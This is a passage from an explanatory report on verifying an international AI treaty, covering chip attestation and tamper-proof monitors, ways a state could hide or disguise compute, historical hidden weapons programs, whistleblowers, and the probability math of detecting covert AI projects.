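Smaller batches of altered devices are harder to catch. With 290, enough to break the MIRI draft's ban in 100 days, the chance of detection falls to 25%. Inspectors would have to test about one device in 100 to raise it to 95%. Aarne and Petrie also point out that a state might need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model.

Comparing samples with one another doesn't reveal a weakness that the designers put in every unit. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They expect commercial security chips to be unsuitable for a lasting treaty, because companies rush products to market and keep the designs secret. Rival blocs could instead design a new device together and make each other justify every choice. Britain and Norway tried this on a small scale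 in a research project that began in 2007, designing a radiation detector to confirm that a warhead was present without revealing its secrets.

If the blocs can't work together, each could build its own version of the security processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The enclosure could also be two nested cases, one from each bloc. Aarne and Petrie guess that this duplication might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of a chip's price. Other countries could also trust the device as long as the two blocs didn't conspire.

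Both governments would still have to check that the factory built the chips as designed. According to *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, no single technique protects well enough against alterations during production. The paper recommends several layers of checks by neutral organizations, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips.

### What a chip's signature proves

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains how recent Nvidia chips produce their signed attestations:

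1. Each chip contains a secret value, fixed in its circuits.
2. When the chip starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware, the basic software that controls it, to produce a signing key.
3. An inspector's computer checks a chain of five certificates that connects this key to Nvidia.
4. The computer then checks the signature on the chip's report and compares the firmware measurements with the expected values.

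A valid attestation report shows that something with the key of a genuine Nvidia chip, running known firmware, has just answered. If inspectors also time the reply, they can put an upper limit on how far away it is. The report doesn't show what the chip was computing. The chain of certificates ends with the manufacturer, so China would have to trust an American company to vouch for China's Nvidia chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei to vouch for Huawei's.

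### When someone extracts a key

Scher and Thiergart consider a stolen private key the main security problem for location checks, because another device can then respond in the chip's place. That device's signatures are valid, so better cryptography doesn't help.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reviews two working attacks on server processors that other researchers published in 2025. Both let someone with physical access to the machine extract secrets that the processor was supposed to protect. On some Intel designs, an attacker could take the signing key and forge reports. The attacks targeted ordinary processors rather than AI chips, but they exploited a weakness that manufacturers can fix only by changing the hardware, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for that.

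Sakurai's alternative is to keep attackers away from the machines. The organization that guards a data center issues a certificate for each processor in it, and can withdraw the certificate if someone removes or compromises the processor. In tests, checking this certificate added about five milliseconds. The design suits a bank that rents computers from a cloud company it trusts, but under a treaty, inspectors may suspect the organization that guards the data center. Because the design assumes that attackers cannot reach the machines, it would work only if inspectors or a neutral body controlled access to them.

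Another approach identifies a chip by physical quirks that are harder to copy than a key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, recognized individual chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses tiny differences in a chip's memory timing and doesn't rely on a key from the manufacturer. These methods would have to work on millions of chips, at different temperatures and as the chips age, before inspectors could accuse anyone based on a mismatch.

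A stolen key lets a state impersonate only one chip, so hiding a 100,000-chip cluster this way would take 100,000 extractions, unless the state could steal the manufacturer's own keys. *The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper supporting the bill of that name, makes this argument for using imperfect location checks now. It concedes that a software check is easier to fool than one in tamper-proof hardware, but says that a large smuggler would have to fool it thousands of times. The argument is weaker under a strict treaty, where a state might need only 290 keys.

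Inspectors could make impersonation harder by requiring each chip to complete a calculation as well as sign a reply. One device with 1,000 stolen keys can sign 1,000 replies, but it can't calculate as fast as 1,000 chips. Honest owners would lose some computing time to these tests, so inspectors would probably keep them short and run them at random times.

### Hardware that enforces the rules

The most ambitious response is to put a trustworthy monitor next to every AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this a flexHEG. Its two main parts are a "guarantee processor", through which all data enters and leaves the chip, and a sealed enclosure around the processor and chip. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the flexHEG erases the signing keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

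An ordinary signed report shows inspectors which firmware a chip is running, while a flexHEG could show them what the chip has done. The guarantee processors on thousands of chips could add up their work and sign a single statement, such as that a model took less than 10^24 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact total or anything else about the model. They could also enforce a limit, for example by stopping a run that reached it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each chip might need an approved update every three months to keep working, so a state that left the agreement would gradually lose the use of its chips.

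Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough if a state wants to keep its cheating secret, because inspectors would notice many broken seals. Enforcing limits on a state that no longer cares who notices requires an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can get around the rules.

An enclosure that destroys chips must almost never do so by mistake. If 100,000 enclosures each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, false alarms would destroy about 100 chips a year, worth about $3 million in total. If the alarm only erased the keys, the state would lose less money, but it might hide a few real break-ins among the accidents. Inspectors would have to examine every affected chip, and perhaps limit how many accidents they would accept.

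Petrie and Aarne estimate that a manufacturer would need one to four years to add this hardware to all leading chip designs. New chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the old ones useless for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, the transition would finish between 2030 and 2034. A monitor that technicians attach to existing chips could be ready sooner. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an estimate of about 18 months of concerted work for a convincing prototype, and Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be designed and tested in less than two years. But an attached monitor may be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip.

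The technology available to customers in 2026 falls well short of this. Recent Nvidia chips sign reports, and Nvidia's tracking software relies on some of the same security functions. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and Petrie and colleagues expect early flexHEGs to compromise on security. The pending Chip Security Act would let officials locate chips but not disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Representative Bill Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, requiring each advanced processor to verify its license before going online.

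### Decoys and false leads

A state can also mislead inspectors without tampering with sensors. It can build decoys that look like hidden data centers, or send inspectors a stream of false tips, to waste their time. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile missile launchers. A later survey for the US Air Force couldn't confirm that aircraft had destroyed any, and concluded that many of the targets had been decoys or ordinary vehicles.

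Suppose inspectors can visit 100 suspected sites a year and the real one is among 200 candidates. If they choose at random, they have a 50% chance of reaching it that year. If the state adds 800 convincing decoys, the chance falls to 10%.

A decoy must match whatever inspectors can measure. An empty building with chillers on the roof might pass for a data center in a photograph, but not in a thermal image or a check of electricity use. To imitate a 10-megawatt data center for 100 days, the state would have to use 24,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $2 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. It could do this at a few sites but probably not at 800. Small data centers are cheaper to imitate, but so many legitimate ones already exist that a state may not need decoys.

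Decoys are safer for the state than forged readings, because owning an empty building with large chillers isn't a violation. False tips are easy to plant and hard to trace. Inspectors can respond by checking leads remotely first and visiting only those that a second source supports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends this order for export controls, with signal-delay checks first and video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Avellar warns that an operator can stage a video inspection more easily than a visit.

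### Sites that states cleaned before inspectors arrived

Before 1991, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear complex at Tuwaitha and checked the material Iraq had declared. They didn't enter other buildings at the complex, where Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium. Their measurements were accurate but limited to what Iraq had chosen to declare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* counts Iraq among several cases in which the inspection system of that time missed undeclared facilities.

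After the Gulf War, inspectors had much stronger powers, and Iraq tried to move its equipment before they could find it. In June 1991, a team arrived at a site near Fallujah as trucks were leaving with huge magnets for separating uranium. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors got their photographs, and Iraq admitted to the enrichment program within two weeks. Iraq also presented a biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, as an animal-feed factory. The building fit that story, but inspectors learned from purchase records that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In 1995, Iraq admitted producing biological weapons.

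Iran and Syria physically cleaned suspect sites, with mixed results. In 2003 Iran delayed IAEA sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran and renovated the building before inspectors could take samples. They still found particles of enriched uranium, and Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there, though much of the highly enriched uranium probably came from second-hand foreign parts. After Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007, Syria removed the wreckage and put up a new building. Inspectors found processed uranium particles there in 2008, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the original building was very likely a reactor. Iran also demolished the Lavisan-Shian site and removed soil before inspectors came in 2004. Their samples showed no nuclear material, but the IAEA noted that the demolition would have made any nuclear material very difficult to detect.

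Cleaning an AI site would be much easier than cleaning a nuclear site. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that inspectors at a data center would find no physical traces distinguishing forbidden from permitted computing. Uranium dust can survive a renovation, but an operator can erase a chip's memory in minutes and carry a model out on a few drives. Inspectors would still find a building with a lot of power and cooling, and perhaps the chips, but probably no proof of what the chips had been used for. They therefore need to collect evidence before they become suspicious, through seals, signed readings and commitments that are already outside the state's control when it starts cleaning.

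### Keeping a forgery consistent

A forger has to match every other source of evidence for as long as the project lasts. Suppose a state falsifies five kinds of record for 100 days, and each has a 0.1% chance per day of revealing a mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is:

1 − 0.999^(5 × 100) ≈ 39%

In March 2003, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase in Niger were not authentic. One letter contained a basic mistake, the signature of a minister who had left office years before the letter's date. Somebody had forged the documents to make Iraq look guilty, and forgers could frame a compliant state in the same way.

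*Suppressing Side Channels* argues that a state hiding AI development has to evade inspectors every time, unlike the usual attacker in computer security, who has to succeed only once, and that inspectors can keep adding sensors without revealing how sensitive those sensors are. The author spent three weeks on the research and doesn't claim to have tested the argument. The argument holds only if getting caught has serious consequences. A state could blame a faulty meter or a dishonest employee, so inspectors would need to preserve the altered device and let other governments examine it.

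A state that has lied once may also find it hard to prove it has stopped. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed much of its stock of banned weapons without inspectors present and kept poor records. When it later said the weapons were gone, many governments didn't believe it. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, partly on the claim that Iraq still had them, and found no stockpiles.

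## Keeping people, money and records secret

Hiding AI development takes people to dig tunnels, rewire meters and write false logs, and any of them might talk to inspectors. A state can vet, watch and threaten these people. Past secret weapons programs give some idea of how well this works.

### How many people would know

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three leading AI models. They found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The "core" contributors numbered 85, 222 and 712, respectively. The companies defined these terms differently, and the lists probably omit many people who built and ran the data centers. However, a hidden project might need fewer researchers, because it could copy published methods and wouldn't have to prepare a product for customers.

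The table gives rough numbers for one site with 100,000 H100e. Only the first row draws on published counts, and the others are guesses.

| Group | Rough number | What they know | Traces they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 100–500 | The purpose of the project and its progress | Fewer papers, unexplained job changes, less foreign travel |
| Technicians | 100–300 | That the site runs AI chips day and night | Recruitment, commuting, orders for spare parts |
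| Builders | 1,000–3,000 at the peak | The power supply, cooling and layout | Phones, temporary housing, wages |
| Suppliers and shippers | Dozens of companies | What the buyer ordered and where it went | Invoices, customs records, bank transfers |
| Officials and guards | 50–200 | That the site is secret, and sometimes why | Budgets, security clearances |

Most of these people wouldn't need to know what the site was for. A state could tell the builders that it was a military communications center and the technicians that it served a weather agency.

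A small violation needs far fewer people. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities have fewer employees and a lower public profile. Research can need even fewer people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A few researchers with one server could do experiments of that size, though they would need many more chips to check that an idea still worked in a large model.

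### Missing papers, workers and parts

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that this probably meant somebody was building a bomb. A similar drop in published AI research would be a weaker clue today, because leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, and a researcher who stops publishing may have joined one of them.

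Inspectors may learn more from job changes. Suppose 2,000 of the world's leading AI researchers live in the inspected state. If 200 of them left their jobs within a year and nobody could say where they had gone, former colleagues and foreign recruiters would notice. A careful state would keep the researchers in their public jobs and give them secret work on the side, or use the staff of a military laboratory that never published much.

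Builders can give away a site even if they know nothing about its purpose. Defense One (2021) reported that analysts at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation used software from Orbital Insight to track construction workers at a new Iranian site deep inside a mountain near Natanz. Satellites couldn't see into the mountain, but changes in the number of workers helped the analysts follow the excavation.

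Foreign purchases exposed much of Libya's nuclear program. In October 2003, American and British intelligence arranged for authorities to stop a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The parts came from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Two months later, Libya agreed to give up its program. The parts were good evidence because few buyers have a lawful use for them.

### When outsiders found past programs

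The table lists six well-known cases. Some dates are approximate, because governments have not released everything they knew.

| Program | Start | When a rival service knew | When strong public evidence appeared | What outsiders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | 1941, from British papers | August 1945 | Germany never learned how close it was to success |
| Soviet biological weapons | Expansion from 1973 | Suspicions in the 1970s, an insider's account in 1989 | 1992 | The size of the program and the range of diseases |
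| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | Partial knowledge in the 1980s, the main method in 1991 | 1991 | The main method and most of the sites |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2001 | By 2002 | August 2002 | Centrifuge work since the 1980s |
| Fordow, Iran | About 2006 | Some time before 2009 | September 2009 | When Iran decided to build it, which is still disputed |
| Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | April 2008 | Most of the construction |

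Soviet intelligence learned of British plans for an atomic bomb in autumn 1941, before the US Army took charge of the American project. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. Ordinary employees could therefore reveal little, but the physicists had to understand the bomb. Two of them, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, independently gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium weapon, so Soviet scientists could compare the two accounts. British security officers had cleared Fuchs despite reports of his communist past, and investigators did not identify him as a spy until 1949.

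A state with a hidden AI project would face the same choice between excluding scarce experts and accepting people it doesn't fully trust. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a capable rival state could recruit agents at every level of an AI project while also hacking its computers and tampering with its hardware.

The Soviet biological program is the most worrying case for inspectors. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then expanded its secret work on them, partly through a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation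 plausible. The breakthrough came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

Iraq began enriching uranium with large magnets after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. American intelligence knew that Iraq was trying to buy centrifuge parts but missed the magnets, partly because the United States had abandoned that method decades earlier. The American target list at the start of the Gulf War contained two nuclear sites, and inspectors later found more than 20. An Iraqi engineer who reached American forces after the war told them about the equipment. Analysts could similarly miss a hidden AI project if they looked only for the newest chips.

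In August 2002, an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters about Natanz. Western agencies probably already knew about it. American analysts had noticed an unexplained building in satellite images of Al Kibar, near Dair Alzour in Syria, but Syria had hidden the reactor's shape with extra walls and a false roof. In spring 2007, Israel shared photographs from inside the building, which it bombed later that year.

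People or stolen material supplied the decisive evidence in most of these cases, and satellites mainly helped confirm it. The National Academies reached a similar judgment about hidden warheads in *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005). They describe moving existing weapons to a secret store as one route to an undeclared arsenal, and they consider a leak by an insider the surest way to find such a store.

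### Programs missing from the list

In six famous cases, the delay before a rival intelligence service had good evidence ranged from zero for the Manhattan Project to about 16 years for the Soviet biological program. An average of these figures would be misleading, because the cases are not a representative sample and no list can include programs that nobody ever found.

Leaving out programs that are still undiscovered makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering any secret program each year, so discovery takes five years on average. A historian who studied a group of programs five years after they began would know of only two thirds of them, and those would have taken an average of about 2.6 years to discover.

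No published study appears to have measured detection times systematically. The nearest equivalent is *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which compares American, British and West German assessments of the Indian and Argentine nuclear programs with what later became known. It measures accuracy rather than speed, and finds that more information about a government's intentions did not by itself improve accuracy. In 1969, British analysts promised six months' warning of an Indian nuclear test in the atmosphere and more for a full-scale underground test, but added that India could prepare a simple demonstration in secret. They gave no warning before India tested a device in May 1974.

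Intelligence agencies can also know that a program exists without knowing how far it has got. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that American agencies remained unsure about South Africa's progress toward a bomb even after the country had started making weapons. According to Hansen (2011) in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, the number and seriousness of the nuclear frauds discovered in Iraq, Libya and elsewhere also surprised analysts.

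There are reasons to think few nuclear weapons programs remain undiscovered. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that states want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which usually require other people to know about them. New leaders have also revealed their predecessors' programs. The first reason applies less to AI, because a government could use a forbidden model for weapons research, hacking or military planning without announcing that it existed.

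### Knowing and proving

A rival intelligence service may discover a project long before it can convince anyone else. Western governments had watched Fordow for some time before they revealed it in September 2009, a few days after Iran told the IAEA that it was building a new enrichment plant. Earlier disclosure would have warned Iran that the site was under surveillance and might have exposed the methods used.

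Intelligence agencies may identify a secret facility without being sure what it is for. In 2007, American intelligence officials told President George W. Bush they were confident that the building at Al Kibar in Syria was a reactor. They had low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel. Bush declined to bomb the building, but Israel bombed it. The IAEA issued its own finding almost four years later.

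Governments can also withhold evidence from the public for political reasons. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States raised the biological program privately with Soviet leaders because they didn't want to endanger their improving relations with Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, publicly confirmed the program in 1992.

International inspectors can help publicly prove what intelligence agencies have learned in secret. The IAEA finds suspected undeclared sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The agencies' methods are secret and their governments have interests of their own, so other countries may not believe them. Evidence that inspectors find themselves is more likely to be believed internationally. The agency that supplied the tip only has to tell inspectors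 where to look, and can keep its source secret.

This works only if inspectors can get in quickly. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets any member request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Scher suggests that an AI agreement could let an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve search warrants. Even with good access, inspectors may take years to reach a conclusion. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished checking for undeclared nuclear activities in 60 of the 132 states under its strongest inspection rules.

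Early warning is useful even without proof. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* argues that earlier detection of Israel's nuclear weapons work would have given other governments more ways to respond. A government that privately learned of a hidden AI project could tighten chip export controls, confront the state's leaders or try to sabotage the site. IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally, which would at least make such private discoveries more likely.

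### Rewards for whistleblowers

A hidden project becomes harder to protect as more people learn about it:

chance that at least one person talks = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^(number of people)

If each person who understands the project has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a team of 30 has a 3% chance of a leak that year. For 300 people the chance is 26%, and for 3,000 it is 95%. This assumes that people decide independently, which is doubtful when they share fears and loyalties.

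The Soviet biological weapons program suggests that this formula can overestimate leaks. If each of its tens of thousands of staff had a 0.1% chance of talking each year, several would have talked every year, yet no senior insider reached the West for 16 years. Most employees probably knew too little, and those who knew enough had few safe ways to tell anyone.

Whistleblower programs are meant to raise the chance that each person who knows about a secret project will report it. Scher would model them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's family. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, and that employees be allowed to see, in confidence, some of what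 their employer has declared, so that an engineer could recognize a false statement. If every employee has these meetings, talking to an inspector is also less likely to expose someone as an informer.

These measures work much better for declared companies than for secret sites. The staff of a hidden project would not be on the list of employees whom inspectors can meet. They might live on a guarded base without private phones, and each might know only part of the work. The Soviet Union built its nuclear facilities in ten closed cities that did not appear on maps, according to the CIA journal article *Cold War Atomic Intel*.

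Threats can work even against people who escape. In August 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a huge collection of weapons documents, which it claimed he had hidden at his chicken farm. Kamel returned to Iraq the following February after promises of a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days. Democracies punish nuclear leakers too. Israeli agents abducted Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who had revealed details of Israel's nuclear program to a British newspaper in 1986, and he spent 18 years in prison.

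### Interviewing scientists

People who would never volunteer information may still reveal it in an interview. Inspectors can question several scientists separately about the same month's work and look for contradictions, which are hard to avoid in a long cover story. Interviews need little new technology, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit.

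A closed state can coach its scientists before inspectors interview them and send a minder to listen. Before the 2003 Iraq war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists privately and to take them abroad with their families. By early March 2003, the UN's chemical and biological inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted the inspectors' terms. Fear of the government explains this reluctance better than knowledge of a secret program, because Iraq no longer had the weapons that inspectors were looking for. Many governments nevertheless took the reluctance as a sign of guilt.

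Better lie detection would make interviews more reliable, but it doesn't exist yet. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their own staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs work as a screening tool. He thinks even a weak signal could help inspectors decide whom to investigate further. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

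Scher also suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a covert project or as customers looking for unregistered chips. These stings might catch private groups and dishonest chip owners, but a state project that recruits only from its own laboratories would be much harder to catch this way.

### Following the money

A hidden site with 100,000 chips would cost about $5 billion to $6 billion, which is a lot for a company to hide but not for a major government. The United States spent more than $100 billion on intelligence in fiscal 2024 and keeps most of the details secret. Even $6 billion would be less than 6% of that year's budget, and a state could spread the cost over several years.

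The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and only a few members of Congress knew what it was for. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into wasteful war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. The secretary of war told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman stopped asking. If a democracy could hide the purpose of so much spending during a war, a state without an independent legislature should find it easier.

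A state's budget is a less promising place to look for a secret AI project than its payments to outsiders. Baker and colleagues suggest audits to check whether an organization's cash flows add up, and note that forging the documents is riskier when employees might report it. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring. Both methods would work best where the money crosses a border.

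*Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year pilot project by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and C4ADS on finding this kind of evidence in public data. Nuclear smugglers set up front companies, forge documents and launder money, but they still use legal systems of trade, finance and transport, which leave records. A new company, a large order for chillers or a lease on an old factory might not look suspicious on its own, but an analyst might take an interest if the same person was behind all three.

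*AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes adapting anti-money-laundering (AML) checks to detect hidden AI training, by combining ownership records, purchases, building permits, job advertisements, electricity data and satellite images. The paper calls the idea "very raw", and most of the databases it names are American, European or commercial. The method would be least useful in a state that keeps such records secret.

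### How far the comparison with weapons programs holds

Nuclear programs leave physical evidence that AI projects don't, such as radioactive debris in the air. The United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test from such debris in 1949, although the CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Scher judges that AI research is harder to find than past programs for weapons of mass destruction, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centers, and it requires relatively few chips.

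In this respect AI is more like biological weapons. A fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax, and a server can run a commercial chatbot or train a forbidden model. The equipment has many lawful buyers, workers can believe they are doing civilian work, and the state can quickly move or erase the most incriminating evidence. The long delay in uncovering the Soviet program is therefore a more relevant precedent than the quick discovery of Natanz.

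A secret AI project has weaknesses that a secret biological weapons program lacks. A large project needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and experts from a small group whose names are mostly public. Those experts may matter less if AI systems take over much of the research. AI researchers also keep code, test results and messages on computers, where a spy can copy them in bulk. Fuchs and Hall had to meet couriers and hand over what they knew in stages, but an insider today could leave with a finished model and its training logs on a few drives. That would come close to proof, though the state could still claim that somebody had forged the logs or trained the model elsewhere.

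The biggest difference between hiding a nuclear weapons program and hiding AI development is speed. Inspectors found Iraq's enrichment program after nine years, but before it had produced enough material for a bomb. If a spy takes a year to report a 100-day training run, the state may have already finished and copied the model.

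## The chance of being caught and how far a hidden project could get

A hidden project has to evade satellites, chip accounting, financial investigators, informers and spies, and detection by any one of them can end it. The danger it poses depends on how likely it is to stay hidden and how long it needs to build something significant.

### Combining the channels

If the monitoring channels work independently of one another:

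chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the first channel's chance of finding the project, p₂ is the second's, and so on. If five channels each have a 30% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the chance of detection is about 83%. This is why researchers favor several layers of monitoring even when each layer is weak on its own. Teague and colleagues, for example, conclude that no single sensor would rule out an underwater data center, but that several together would make one much harder to hide.

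The formula applies only to channels that could all reveal the same project, because a state can avoid the rest by choosing another method.

Even for a single project, 83% is too high, because the channels tend to fail together. Koopmanschap and Barten note that surveillance aircraft need access to a country's airspace and power monitoring needs help from its utilities. A closed state can refuse both. Splitting the work among many small sites makes satellite images, power records and inspections all less effective, and finishing a site before the agreement starts removes most of the evidence from construction, purchases and hiring.

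Suppose half of all hidden projects are careless and half are careful, and each channel has a 55% chance of finding a careless project but only a 5% chance of finding a careful one. The average is still 30% per channel. Five channels would catch 98% of the careless projects but only 23% of the careful ones, or about 60% overall. A state with experienced security services would expect to run a careful project, so the 23% matters more than the 60% average.

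Time favors the inspecting side. If a project has a 10% chance of discovery each year:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

At the same yearly rate, the chance of being caught during a single 100-day training run is only about 3%. So monitoring that would probably expose a ten-year research program could easily miss one short violation.

The 65% figure also assumes that every project is equally easy to find. If half have a 19% yearly chance of discovery and half have a 1% chance, the average is still 10% in the first year, but inspectors would find only 49% of all projects within ten years. They would catch most of the easy-to-find projects early, and 88% of those still hidden after a decade would be the hard-to-find ones.

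Years without a discovery are weak evidence that a state is complying. Suppose analysts initially see a 20% chance that a state has a hidden project. If such a project had a 65% chance of being detected within ten years, finding nothing in that time would lower their estimate to about 8%. If the chance of detection were 49%, their estimate would fall to about 11%.

Published guesses about the overall chance of being caught are fairly high. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A thought espionage was more than 70% likely to uncover a covert project if the major powers had agreed to dismantle their chip industries. A member of the group told another reader that even today's methods seemed very likely to uncover a project with about 500,000 H100e, though the group was less sure of this. Neither guess is based on a count of past cases.

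### Fewer than one flag in a hundred

Inspectors also have to pick the hidden site out from innocent ones, which raises the same false-alarm problem as workload classification. Suppose they screen 10,000 innocent sites and one hidden site with a method that has a 1% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of flagging the hidden site. On average:

false flags = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

correct flags = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

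share of flags that are correct = 0.8 ÷ 100.8 ≈ 0.8%

Only about one flag in 126 is correct, even though the method is right about 99% of innocent sites.

The problem gets worse as the hidden site gets smaller, because more innocent sites resemble it. The table applies the same error rates to the worldwide data-center counts that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

| Size of hidden site | Data centers at least that large | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
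|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e (10 MW) | 335–1,325 | 3–13 | 6–19% |
| 100 H100e (0.1 MW) | 10,000–30,000 | 100–300 | 0.3–0.8% |

The counts for large sites are probably too low, since they omit some corporate and Chinese facilities. The bottom row also leaves out ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that millions of mid-size commercial customers have loads of around 0.1 megawatts. A million of them would produce 10,000 false flags. An 80% chance of flagging such a small site is optimistic.

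Follow-up checks make each remaining flag much more likely to be correct. In the example with 10,000 sites, inspectors could compare each flagged site's electricity use with its industrial output. Suppose this check clears 95% of the innocent flagged sites and keeps 80% of the hidden projects flagged. On average, about five false flags and 0.64 correct ones would remain, so inspectors would have only five or six buildings to visit. The share of correct flags would rise from 0.8% to 11%.

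But each extra check can also rule out the hidden site by mistake. The electricity comparison lowers the chance of finding it from 80% to 64%. Inspectors who can make 101 visits should therefore skip the comparison and visit every flagged site. If they can make only ten, the comparison is well worth the loss, because visiting ten of the 101 flagged sites at random would find the hidden one only about 8% of the time.

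These calculations assume that the two checks' errors are independent. A data center inside a smelter might pass both checks if the state also falsified the smelter's output. The most useful second check depends on different evidence, such as a tip from an employee.

### When cheating pays

During the Cold War, mathematicians began to study how an inspector with limited resources should watch someone who might cheat. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Dresher introduced these "inspection games" in 1962 and Kuhn followed in 1963, with American and Soviet arms control in mind. In the simplest version, a state cheats if:

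gain from cheating > chance of being caught × penalty

If the penalty is four times the gain, a 25% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but detection has to be certain if the penalty only equals the gain.

This version assumes that the state keeps what it gained even when caught, as it would if it had already trained a model and copied it. If inspectors find the project early enough to stop it, the state loses the gain as well, and the chance of detection needed to deter it falls to:

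gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the penalty is four times the gain, the chance of being caught needed to deter a state is 20% when detection comes early enough to deny it the gain, and 25% when it comes too late. If the penalty equals the gain, those figures are 50% and 100%. Early detection therefore matters most when governments can't agree on severe penalties.

False accusations weaken deterrence because they punish states that comply. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes games in which inspectors can both miss a violation and raise a false alarm. If a false alarm brings the same penalty as a real violation, cheating pays when:

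gain > (chance of detection − chance of false accusation) × penalty

Suppose the penalty for cheating is twice the gain and the chance of detection is 60%. Without false accusations, a state that cheats would expect to lose more than it gains. But if a compliant state still has a 20% chance of being punished, cheating raises that chance by only 40 percentage points, and cheating becomes the better choice. Follow-up inspections that clear innocent states therefore also help deter cheating.

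Inspectors have incentives too. They would rather save money if nobody is cheating, and a state would rather cheat if nobody is inspecting, so neither side can safely settle on one course. In the version that *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes, both sides end up acting partly at random:

inspection rate = gain from cheating ÷ penalty

cheating rate = cost of an inspection ÷ reward for catching a cheat

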